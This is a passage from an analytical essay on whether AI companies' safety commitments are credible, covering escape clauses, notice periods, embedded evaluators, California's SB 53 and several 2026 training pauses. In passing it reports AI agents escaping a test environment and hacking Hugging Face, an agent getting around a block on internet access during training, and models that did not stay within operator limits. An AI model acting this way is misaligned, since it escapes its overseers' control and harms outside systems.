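|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | 10.4 | 12 |
| Free escape when the outside body confirms the reason | 5.6 | 7.2 |
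| Escape for a price of 6 when it confirms the reason | 9.2 | 10.8 |

Being believed is worth 10, so no company adopts the restraint without an escape clause, and every company adopts it if it can escape without penalty. The two kinds of company act differently only under the third rule.

A clause allowing withdrawal without penalty can work if the circumstances it covers are rare and checkable. Suppose withdrawal normally carries a penalty of 30 but carries none in a confirmed emergency, which happens one time in ten. Without the clause, the sincere company's expected loss would be 10.6, and it would not adopt the restraint. With the clause, its expected loss is 7.6, while the opportunist's is 12.1, mostly because the opportunist would have to keep the restraint the other nine times. So a narrow clause allows a penalty heavy enough to deter opportunists without also deterring sincere companies.

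"A rival is ahead" is a poor trigger because it is neither rare nor easy to check. If three companies each lead a third of the time, any one of them is behind two-thirds of the time. If escape is free and R is 8, an opportunist would then expect to lose about 6.7, so it would adopt the restraint. An opportunist is also most likely to want a way out when a rival is ahead.

The problem gets worse if the company alone judges whether the condition has been met. It can then say so whenever this suits it, and can again withdraw the restraint without consequence. Anthropic's 2024 clause applied even when a rival was only about to cross a danger threshold. Outsiders could hardly have checked this, because it depended on unreleased models. Williams and Freund observe that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

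A better escape clause would require an outside evaluator or regulator to confirm that a named rival had released a model above a stated threshold without a stated safeguard. It would also place some burden on the company that used it. OpenAI's 2025 clause imposes a small burden, since the company must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but OpenAI decides whether it has met those conditions.

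### Notice periods and boards

A company can also make withdrawal slower. Suppose the restraint would bind for a year, R is 3, and the company must give six months' notice of any change. An opportunist that announces its withdrawal when the restraint starts to bind must still keep it for six months, which costs 4.5. Its total cost would be 4 + 4.5 + 3 = 11.5, so it doesn't adopt the restraint. The sincere company adopts and keeps the restraint, at a total cost of 8. An opportunist can avoid most of the cost of the notice period if it foresees when the restraint will bind and gives notice early, but people then learn of the withdrawal while they can still act on it.

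Even a shorter notice period would have affected one of Anthropic's changes. The company narrowed its security rule eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. With a 90-day notice period, it would have had to announce the change by 21 February or release the model under the old wording.

The company can delete a notice period without giving notice, unless the notice rule also covers changes to itself. Even then the company can break the rule, but a breach is harder to present as an update.

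Approval by an independent board makes withdrawal harder only if the board might refuse. Anthropic's board approved the 2026 rewrite, and outsiders can't tell whether it ever rejected an earlier draft. Directors also need information that executives control. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring, who write as Not For Private Gain (2026), report that state attorneys general obtained commitments that left OpenAI's nonprofit in full control of a narrow set of decisions. The critics see early signs that the nonprofit is not supervising the company as closely as the agreements intended. They suspect that it lacks the staff and access to do so, but concede that much of the relevant information is not public.

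Whoever can replace the directors can undo their veto. Staff and investors can sometimes overturn a board's decision too, as happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general are probably harder to undo because the company made them to officials who can go to court.

### Contracts

A company could write a restraint into a contract, so that the other party can sue if the company withdraws it. The choice of partner matters because the two sides can normally cancel or amend a contract if both agree. A customer waiting for the next model would be a bad partner for a pause commitment, since it would gladly release the company. A safety nonprofit would be better, and so would employees whose contracts promised them a large payment if the company dropped the policy that was in place when they joined.

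The size of the payment raises a legal difficulty, because American courts generally won't enforce an agreed sum that is plainly a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. It is hard to say what a nonprofit loses when an AI company drops a promise to pause. A deposit that the company has already handed over might avoid some of that legal dispute. It would also be a reducible cost, the kind that did best in Quek's experiments.

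Patell and Guest discuss a more drastic approach, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. The actor makes an action very difficult or impossible, instead of making it expensive. AI companies have few options of this kind. A company that deletes a dangerous model can usually train it again, and one that closes its defence sales office can open another.

### Evaluators inside the company

A penalty deters only companies that expect outsiders to find out. Suppose a company keeps its rule on the website but quietly stops following it, and the penalty if discovered is 8. If discovery is 50% likely, the expected penalty is only 4 and the opportunist's total is 8, so it adopts the restraint. If discovery becomes 90% likely, the expected penalty rises to 7.2 and the total to 11.2, so the opportunist doesn't adopt the restraint, even though outsiders react no more harshly to broken promises than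 before.

Embedded evaluators could raise the chance of discovery. They come from outside organisations and work within an AI company with access to its systems. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, after its AI agents had escaped from a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

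About a month later, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover.

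These terms followed a dispute over what outsiders could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CSET had warned in 2023 that transparency for the sake of signalling would conflict with privacy and security. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three planned tiers and needs approval to publish.

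OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is studying misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader.
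- Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

This work is useful, and Zvi welcomed it, but he argued that it falls well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

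Apollo's publication terms are better than this suggests. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers that it refused.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Three safety researchers it had recently fired judged the company more harshly. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

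Altman's pledge was probably diluted after only nine weeks, though OpenAI could still show that the programme was just a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Zvi thought the programme plausibly met that commitment, but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger one.

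Zvi notes that none of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the largest gap in the evaluations for anyone trying to judge a company's sincerity. An evaluator who checked this could have told outsiders whether OpenAI was giving safety research the 20% of compute it had promised. METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to filling the gap, because its findings can cover company practices.

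Both companies can still undo these arrangements. They choose their evaluators, set the scope and can decline to renew. An evaluator's main protection is that it can complain publicly. This protects METR, which has the right to dispute redactions, more than it protects an organisation that needs permission to publish. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, and a company could not end a legal requirement by letting a contract expire.

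### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest requirements on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company will update it, including any criteria that trigger an update, so the law encourages companies to state their grounds for revision in advance.

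A company may still change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change, so the new rule can apply before anyone outside the company has seen it. A company could loosen a rule, release a model eight days later and explain the change three weeks after that. It would have to publish a report with the release summarising how it had followed its framework, and a careful reader might notice the difference there.

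The law penalises a company that fails to follow its own framework or publish a required document, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company the law covers, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the embarrassment of losing a case would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

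SB 53 increases the penalty for breaching a framework but hardly changes the consequences of openly withdrawing a restraint, so a company that expects to break its framework can amend it first. Observers still benefit, because they learn much more from a published change with a stated reason than from a rule the company has secretly stopped following. The law also makes breaches easier to detect by forbidding retaliation against safety staff who report violations to the authorities.

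Anthropic supported the bill before it passed. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reported the company's argument that the law would stop rivals from rolling back their safety commitments to gain an edge. This was too optimistic, at least for the commitments inside a framework, because the law lets a company roll them back as long as it publishes a justification. It does not let a company stop publishing altogether.

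Anthropic then separated its legal duties from its best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. To comply with SB 53 and similar rules, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. It wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". One reasonable argument for this separation is that a document a court may enforce needs cautious wording, so a company might promise more in a voluntary policy than in a legal one.

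The drawback is that the penalty for breaking one's own framework probably doesn't cover the more ambitious promises. If Anthropic broke a rule that appeared only in its scaling policy, it could argue that the legal duty covers only the other document. The attorney general might answer that the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and that the scaling policy fits this definition too. The ban on misleading statements should apply either way, since it covers anything a company claims about managing such risks. But the ban would not stop Anthropic from openly withdrawing a voluntary promise, and Anthropic may not have to publish a justification for doing so.

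Every company under the law faces the same incentive. If breaking a legal framework brings a penalty and breaking a voluntary policy does not, companies will tend to limit the legal framework to promises they are sure they can keep. An observer should therefore check which document contains a promise, and give more credit to a company that moves a demanding rule from its voluntary policy into its legal framework.

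Other laws may cost companies more. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He accused it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, and wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he describes as risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

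No court has ruled on these claims. If Bonta won that remedy, the penalty would grow with the company's gains, so unlike a fixed fine, it would not matter less as the company got richer. Liability for deception would still mostly punish a company for claiming to follow a rule it doesn't follow, and it might even encourage companies to withdraw promises sooner.

A company cannot repeal a law such as California's SB 53, but the state legislature can amend it, an attorney general can decide not to sue, and Congress can override it. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between an AI developer and a federal agency. In military work, where several of the reversals took place, the company and its customer could therefore agree on terms that displace part of the law.

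## What is a new restraint worth from a company that withdrew an earlier one?

Nine months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it announced that it had delayed training its next model. OpenAI, which had weakened several restraints in earlier years, stopped some of its training twice in 2026 and shelved a model it had planned to release. No law required either company to do this, and either can change its mind.

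### Promises, and losses already taken

A reversal lowers observers' confidence in the company and, if the company suffered little for it, also makes its next promise weaker evidence of sincerity. If the company gives something up immediately, observers still have less confidence in it, but the sacrifice is about as good evidence as it would have been before the reversal. An opportunist that would not have given up a quarter's revenue then has no obvious reason to do so now.

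Suppose a reversal has left an observer 40% confident that a company is sincere. If the company makes a new promise that 90% of sincere companies and 80% of opportunists would make, the observer's confidence should rise to 43%. If the company instead takes a loss that 60% of sincere companies and 20% of opportunists would take, the observer's confidence should rise to 67%.

The weak point in this reasoning is that a company that has lost people's trust has more to gain by winning it back. In the earlier example, the opportunist kept the $100 million contract because a reputation for safety was worth only $60 million to it. If its researchers were resigning and its critics were organising, that reputation might be worth $120 million, and the company would give up the contract. If 40% of opportunists would now do the same, the observer's confidence that the company is sincere should rise only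 to 50%. A sacrifice is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity if the company made it before it came under pressure, or without much publicity.

### Mythos and the training delay

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, the same month it dropped its pause commitment. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic offered them only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In October he estimated that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company.

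Outsiders could see when Mythos went on general sale, but they have only Anthropic's word for how early it was ready. The partners had access in the meantime, so Anthropic did not forgo every benefit of the model. It also told the public in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release, which advertised the model's power. Still, a four-month wait is long in this industry, and Anthropic spent nearly all of it under a policy that no longer contained the general promise to pause. (According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. That reduced the safety benefit of holding it back, though not the commercial sacrifice.)

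The six-week training delay is shorter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph of Amodei's November essay in which he explains that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve alignment and security. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

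Anthropic is holding back training until its safeguards are good enough, which is close to what it promised in its 2023 policy. But in 2023 it tried to publish the standard in advance, whereas the essay gives no standard that an outsider could apply in January.

The delay costs Anthropic nothing in current sales because its existing models stay available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company had released two upgraded models on 9 November, three weeks before the essay (Tech Trenches). The loss should come later in 2027, when the delayed model would have gone on sale. It could be large, because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*).

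Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on their later training, as it would have done anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up very little. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake delay. That seems likely if Anthropic made up the delay entirely, because many employees must have known the original schedule, but much less likely if the delay was real and happened to suit Anthropic's plans.

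Tech Trenches' broader complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November start date or will see the January one, so nobody can audit the delay. This is slightly too strong, because by the blog's own account METR had people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, probably including when the company made the decision. They may know what the schedule was. But Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public may not learn what METR knows.

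Eadicicco reported the pause in general releases, which Tech Trenches describes as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic's misuse filters improve. The hold affects sales sooner than the training delay does. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases anything, but not which models it would have released without the hold.

Anthropic alone decides when both restraints end. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives its co-founders 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. New shareholders therefore can't force the company to start training early or to wait.

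Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI, which the company hasn't confirmed and some experts doubt. Earlier in the year, however, several of Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests, and the company responded by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations and some of its riskier training. After those break-ins, an opportunist would have wanted to look careful even without a new incident.

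Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the essay. Investors may have liked the delay, but a major index was also adding the stock at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it.

### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic probably disclosed the delay before the essay appeared. It filed its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported the same day that the prospectus's risk factors disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model. Anthropic said the delay was to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. The risk factors ran to about 94 pages, so an ordinary investor could easily have missed the disclosure.

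EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that Anthropic warned investors safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue. It also told them that its directors' duty to the public could conflict with shareholders' financial interests.

Tech Trenches treats the October and November delays as one. They are probably the same delay, since both concern the next frontier model, last longer than a month and are meant to protect the weights. But the October disclosure, as reported, gives no start or end date and doesn't mention alignment. The November delay could also be an extension of an earlier one.

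If the disclosure and the essay describe the same delay, investors could have read about it 24 days before trading began. The essay came too late to affect how much Anthropic raised, but the disclosure came early enough to do so. In that case, critics can't fairly accuse the company of hiding the delay until it had the money.

A false statement in a prospectus is also easier to sue over than one in an essay. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue the company if its registration documents contain a materially false statement or leave out something important that makes the rest misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Shareholders can also sue over an essay by the chief executive of a listed company, but they generally have to show that he lied or was reckless.

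Fear of a lawsuit makes a company less likely to announce a delay it has not made, so the announcement becomes better evidence of sincerity. Suppose 60% of sincere companies and 10% of opportunists would really delay training and announce it, and another 30% of opportunists would announce a delay they had not made. A sincere company is then 1.5 times as likely as an opportunist to make the announcement (0.6 / 0.4). If fear of a lawsuit cuts the share of opportunists making false announcements to 5%, a sincere company is 4 times as likely to make it (0.6 / 0.15).

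The higher ratio applies only to what Anthropic told investors. A company can hardly be wrong when it warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains", and its lawyers want it to list every danger they can think of. The statement that it had chosen to delay a training run is more valuable because it is a claim about the past and can be false. The legal risk doesn't mean that a regulator checked the facts, and Anthropic states on the cover page that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the document's accuracy.

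### The reassigned staff and the 14-day wait

Nolan reports that before Anthropic began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, it had moved dozens. They came mostly from the teams that build and run its models, and will work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people is roughly 2% of its staff. That understates the sacrifice, because people who know how to train frontier models are much harder to replace than the average employee. But Anthropic can end this ongoing expense by moving them back, and outsiders would probably not notice if it did so a few at a time. Some of these people may also do work the business needs anyway, since Anthropic would want to stop thieves from copying its models even if it cared only about profit.

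The 14-day wait has barely burdened Anthropic so far. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, and he calls Anthropic's version an experiment.

How much progress Anthropic loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how much faster research goes with it than with the old one. Suppose it goes 20% faster. Anthropic would then lose about three days of progress in a 14-day wait, and 12 to 18 days in a wait of 60 to 90. If each new model speeds up research by more than this, the loss grows in proportion. METR estimated in November that capability on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, and it attributed most of the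 speed-up to the company's own use of AI.

Even so, three days for each new model would deter few opportunists. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei describes no outside check on the 14 days and no published log of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and the boundary is blurry because a better method for finding a model's mistakes, for instance, can also help engineers build a stronger model.

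After rejecting a general pause, Amodei made another promise almost in passing. He said he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a sort of pause commitment, made nine months after Anthropic withdrew the last one, but it is much weaker because it depends on a change in what Anthropic's leaders believe. The 2023 commitment depended on whether a safeguard was missing, which outsiders could at least argue about.

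OpenAI published a similar statement on the same day. According to Tech Trenches, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Altman and Brockman set no threshold or timeline for the commitment and named nobody to enforce it. Almost any company, sincere or not, would make either promise. After the reversals of the past three years, an observer should give both very little weight.

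### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's August pause, which followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, was short. The company says it restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

OpenAI announced another pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got around a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with other work in which those models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

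On 28 September news broke that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI said it needed to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI shelved the model six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so it gave up a quick response to a strong competitor. Outsiders can also verify this restraint more easily than a training pause, because they can see whether the model is on sale.

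OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's delay of Mythos. Mythos apparently did what its users asked, and Anthropic worried about what some of them would ask for. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits its operators set, a defect that would matter a great deal to business customers. An opportunist might well have shelved it too, rather than sell agents that might break into someone's computer while OpenAI was already facing investigations over Hugging Face.

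It is harder to tell how far OpenAI has resumed training. It promised to restart the training it paused in September only once it was confident in additional safeguards, so it alone decides when the pause ends. By mid-November METR was studying misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, but METR can do that with records from before the pause, so that work doesn't show that training has resumed. Zvi, writing about Anthropic's prospectus, was already waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI releases that soon, it will have skipped a version and lost perhaps a few months of sales.

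The table compares the restraints. In every case, the company that adopted the restraint also decides when it ends.

| Restraint | What the company gave up | Can outsiders verify it? | Did it follow an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos held back, February to June | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | The release date, but not when it was ready | None known |
| Anthropic: pretraining delayed to January | At least six weeks | Partly, through the prospectus and perhaps METR | Anthropic says not |
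| Anthropic: hold on general release | Early sales of newer models | Only that nothing comes out | None named |
| Anthropic: staff moved to safety work | Some work on new capabilities | Hardly | None named |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Nearly nothing so far | No known check | No |
| OpenAI: August training pause | Two weeks, and a delay to its largest run | Hardly | Yes |
| OpenAI: September training pause | An unknown amount of training time | Hardly | Yes |
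| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Sales of a nearly finished model | Yes | It followed poor results in internal tests |

### Is Anthropic "not a safe AI company"?

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". The signatories wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint reports that they include the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed. Some signatories want AI to advance more slowly, and others want it to go faster.

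They accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly stepping back from earlier commitments, including the pause commitment it withdrew. The Center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

The statement makes two charges that an observer should judge separately. The charge that Anthropic isn't safe may be correct even if every sacrifice in the table was genuine, because a company can sincerely care about safety and still build something very dangerous. The charge about its reputation concerns sincerity, and the word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic openly announced that it was withdrawing the pause commitment, though it had been much less open about some of its changes in 2025.

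Amodei had answered a similar attack in October. Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, had posted a list of nine things that made him doubt what Anthropic stood for. The list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, the new scaling policy and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied by listing choices that he said had cost the company a lot commercially.

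Some of Amodei's examples are better evidence of sincerity than others. Anthropic's essays and risk reports take work but give up little revenue. Its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control gives up customers, and so do its filters against biological weapons. Amodei admits the filters block enough legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser rules. Any biologist can check this by asking Claude a few questions about their work, so it may be the easiest of Anthropic's sacrifices to verify. He also mentions the delay of Mythos and the dispute with the Pentagon.

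Amodei called the computing deals and the automation ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items on Calvin's list better, and he defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility.

Both lists can be accurate. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, while Calvin's suggests that it has not been willing to give up what it wants most, a place at the front of the race to build AI that improves AI. Amodei's theory of change requires that place, because he thinks a leading company can pull the others towards better practices. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic is acting on principle or ambition, since either would be a reason to stay in front.

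Zvi's assessment in October fell between the two. He accepted that Amodei's examples had come at substantial cost and did not think any of them was a scheme, but he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. He was more critical after reading the prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he inferred that the company was playing down its willingness to pay for safety, that it would not slow down on its own, and that its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI.

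The training delay counts somewhat against that reading, because Anthropic did slow one project on its own. But a six-week delay doesn't put the plan at risk. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, a draft of the prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive. Nothing Anthropic gave up in 2026 came close to the hardest test, which would be falling clearly behind its competitors because safety required it.

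In December Zvi again wrote that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term. He saw no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if AI can't be built safely, or why Anthropic would then stop. This objection has little to do with sincerity, because someone can sincerely promise to stop and still never become convinced that the time has come, particularly when stopping would end the company.

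Anthropic also asked for different rules in private than in public. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress and that leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. After criticism, an Anthropic employee said the company would change that part. In the November essay, Amodei proposed giving a government agency broader powers to block models and said states should be free to go further than federal law.

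The November version may reflect a change of mind, or the public version may always have been more generous. Until Anthropic supports a bill worded as strongly as the essay, observers should probably rely more on the draft.

The evidence supports giving Anthropic moderate credit for 2026 and OpenAI less. Anthropic held Mythos back before its critics had organised, so that delay is harder to explain as an attempt to repair its reputation. Its motive for the training delay is more doubtful, because by October the company had a damaged reputation and a share sale coming. The prospectus gives some assurance that the training delay happened, but none about the reason for it. OpenAI gave up training time and a product, but each time something had already gone wrong, so an opportunist would also have had strong reasons to stop.

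### What can observers check by early 2027?

The first check comes in January, when Anthropic must either start pretraining or extend the delay. Suppose a sincere company would extend with probability 0.4 and an opportunist with probability 0.1. An observer at even odds should become 80% confident that Anthropic is sincere if it extends, and drop only to 40% if it starts on time, because a sincere company might have finished the work. Starting on time would look better if Anthropic described what it had changed and let METR say whether the change was real.

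Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company should follow within a few months. Its lawyers will have to decide what to say about the delay, and investors can compare the report with Amodei's essay. If the report describes the delay as shorter or less costly than he did, it is more likely to be right.

Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise these voluntary steps over time. Anthropic could do so by adding the 14-day wait and the new security standard to its scaling policy or, better, to the framework that California law requires it to follow. It could also publish a log of how it used each new model during the 14 days. If it releases another frontier model and reports nothing about the wait, observers should assume the experiment has lapsed.

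The resources a company gives to safety can also be compared over time. Anthropic reported that safety work used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week in July. If more than 100 people have moved to safety work, that share should be higher in early 2027. A company can easily pick a favourable week, so an average over several months would be more convincing.

OpenAI could announce the date it ended its September pause and name the safeguards that justified restarting. When it releases the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, it could publish the new model's results on the tests that the shelved model failed, ideally with someone outside OpenAI running them. Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI should end around mid-March. If OpenAI renews the arrangement and widens Apollo's access, its claim that the programme was only a beginning will look more credible.
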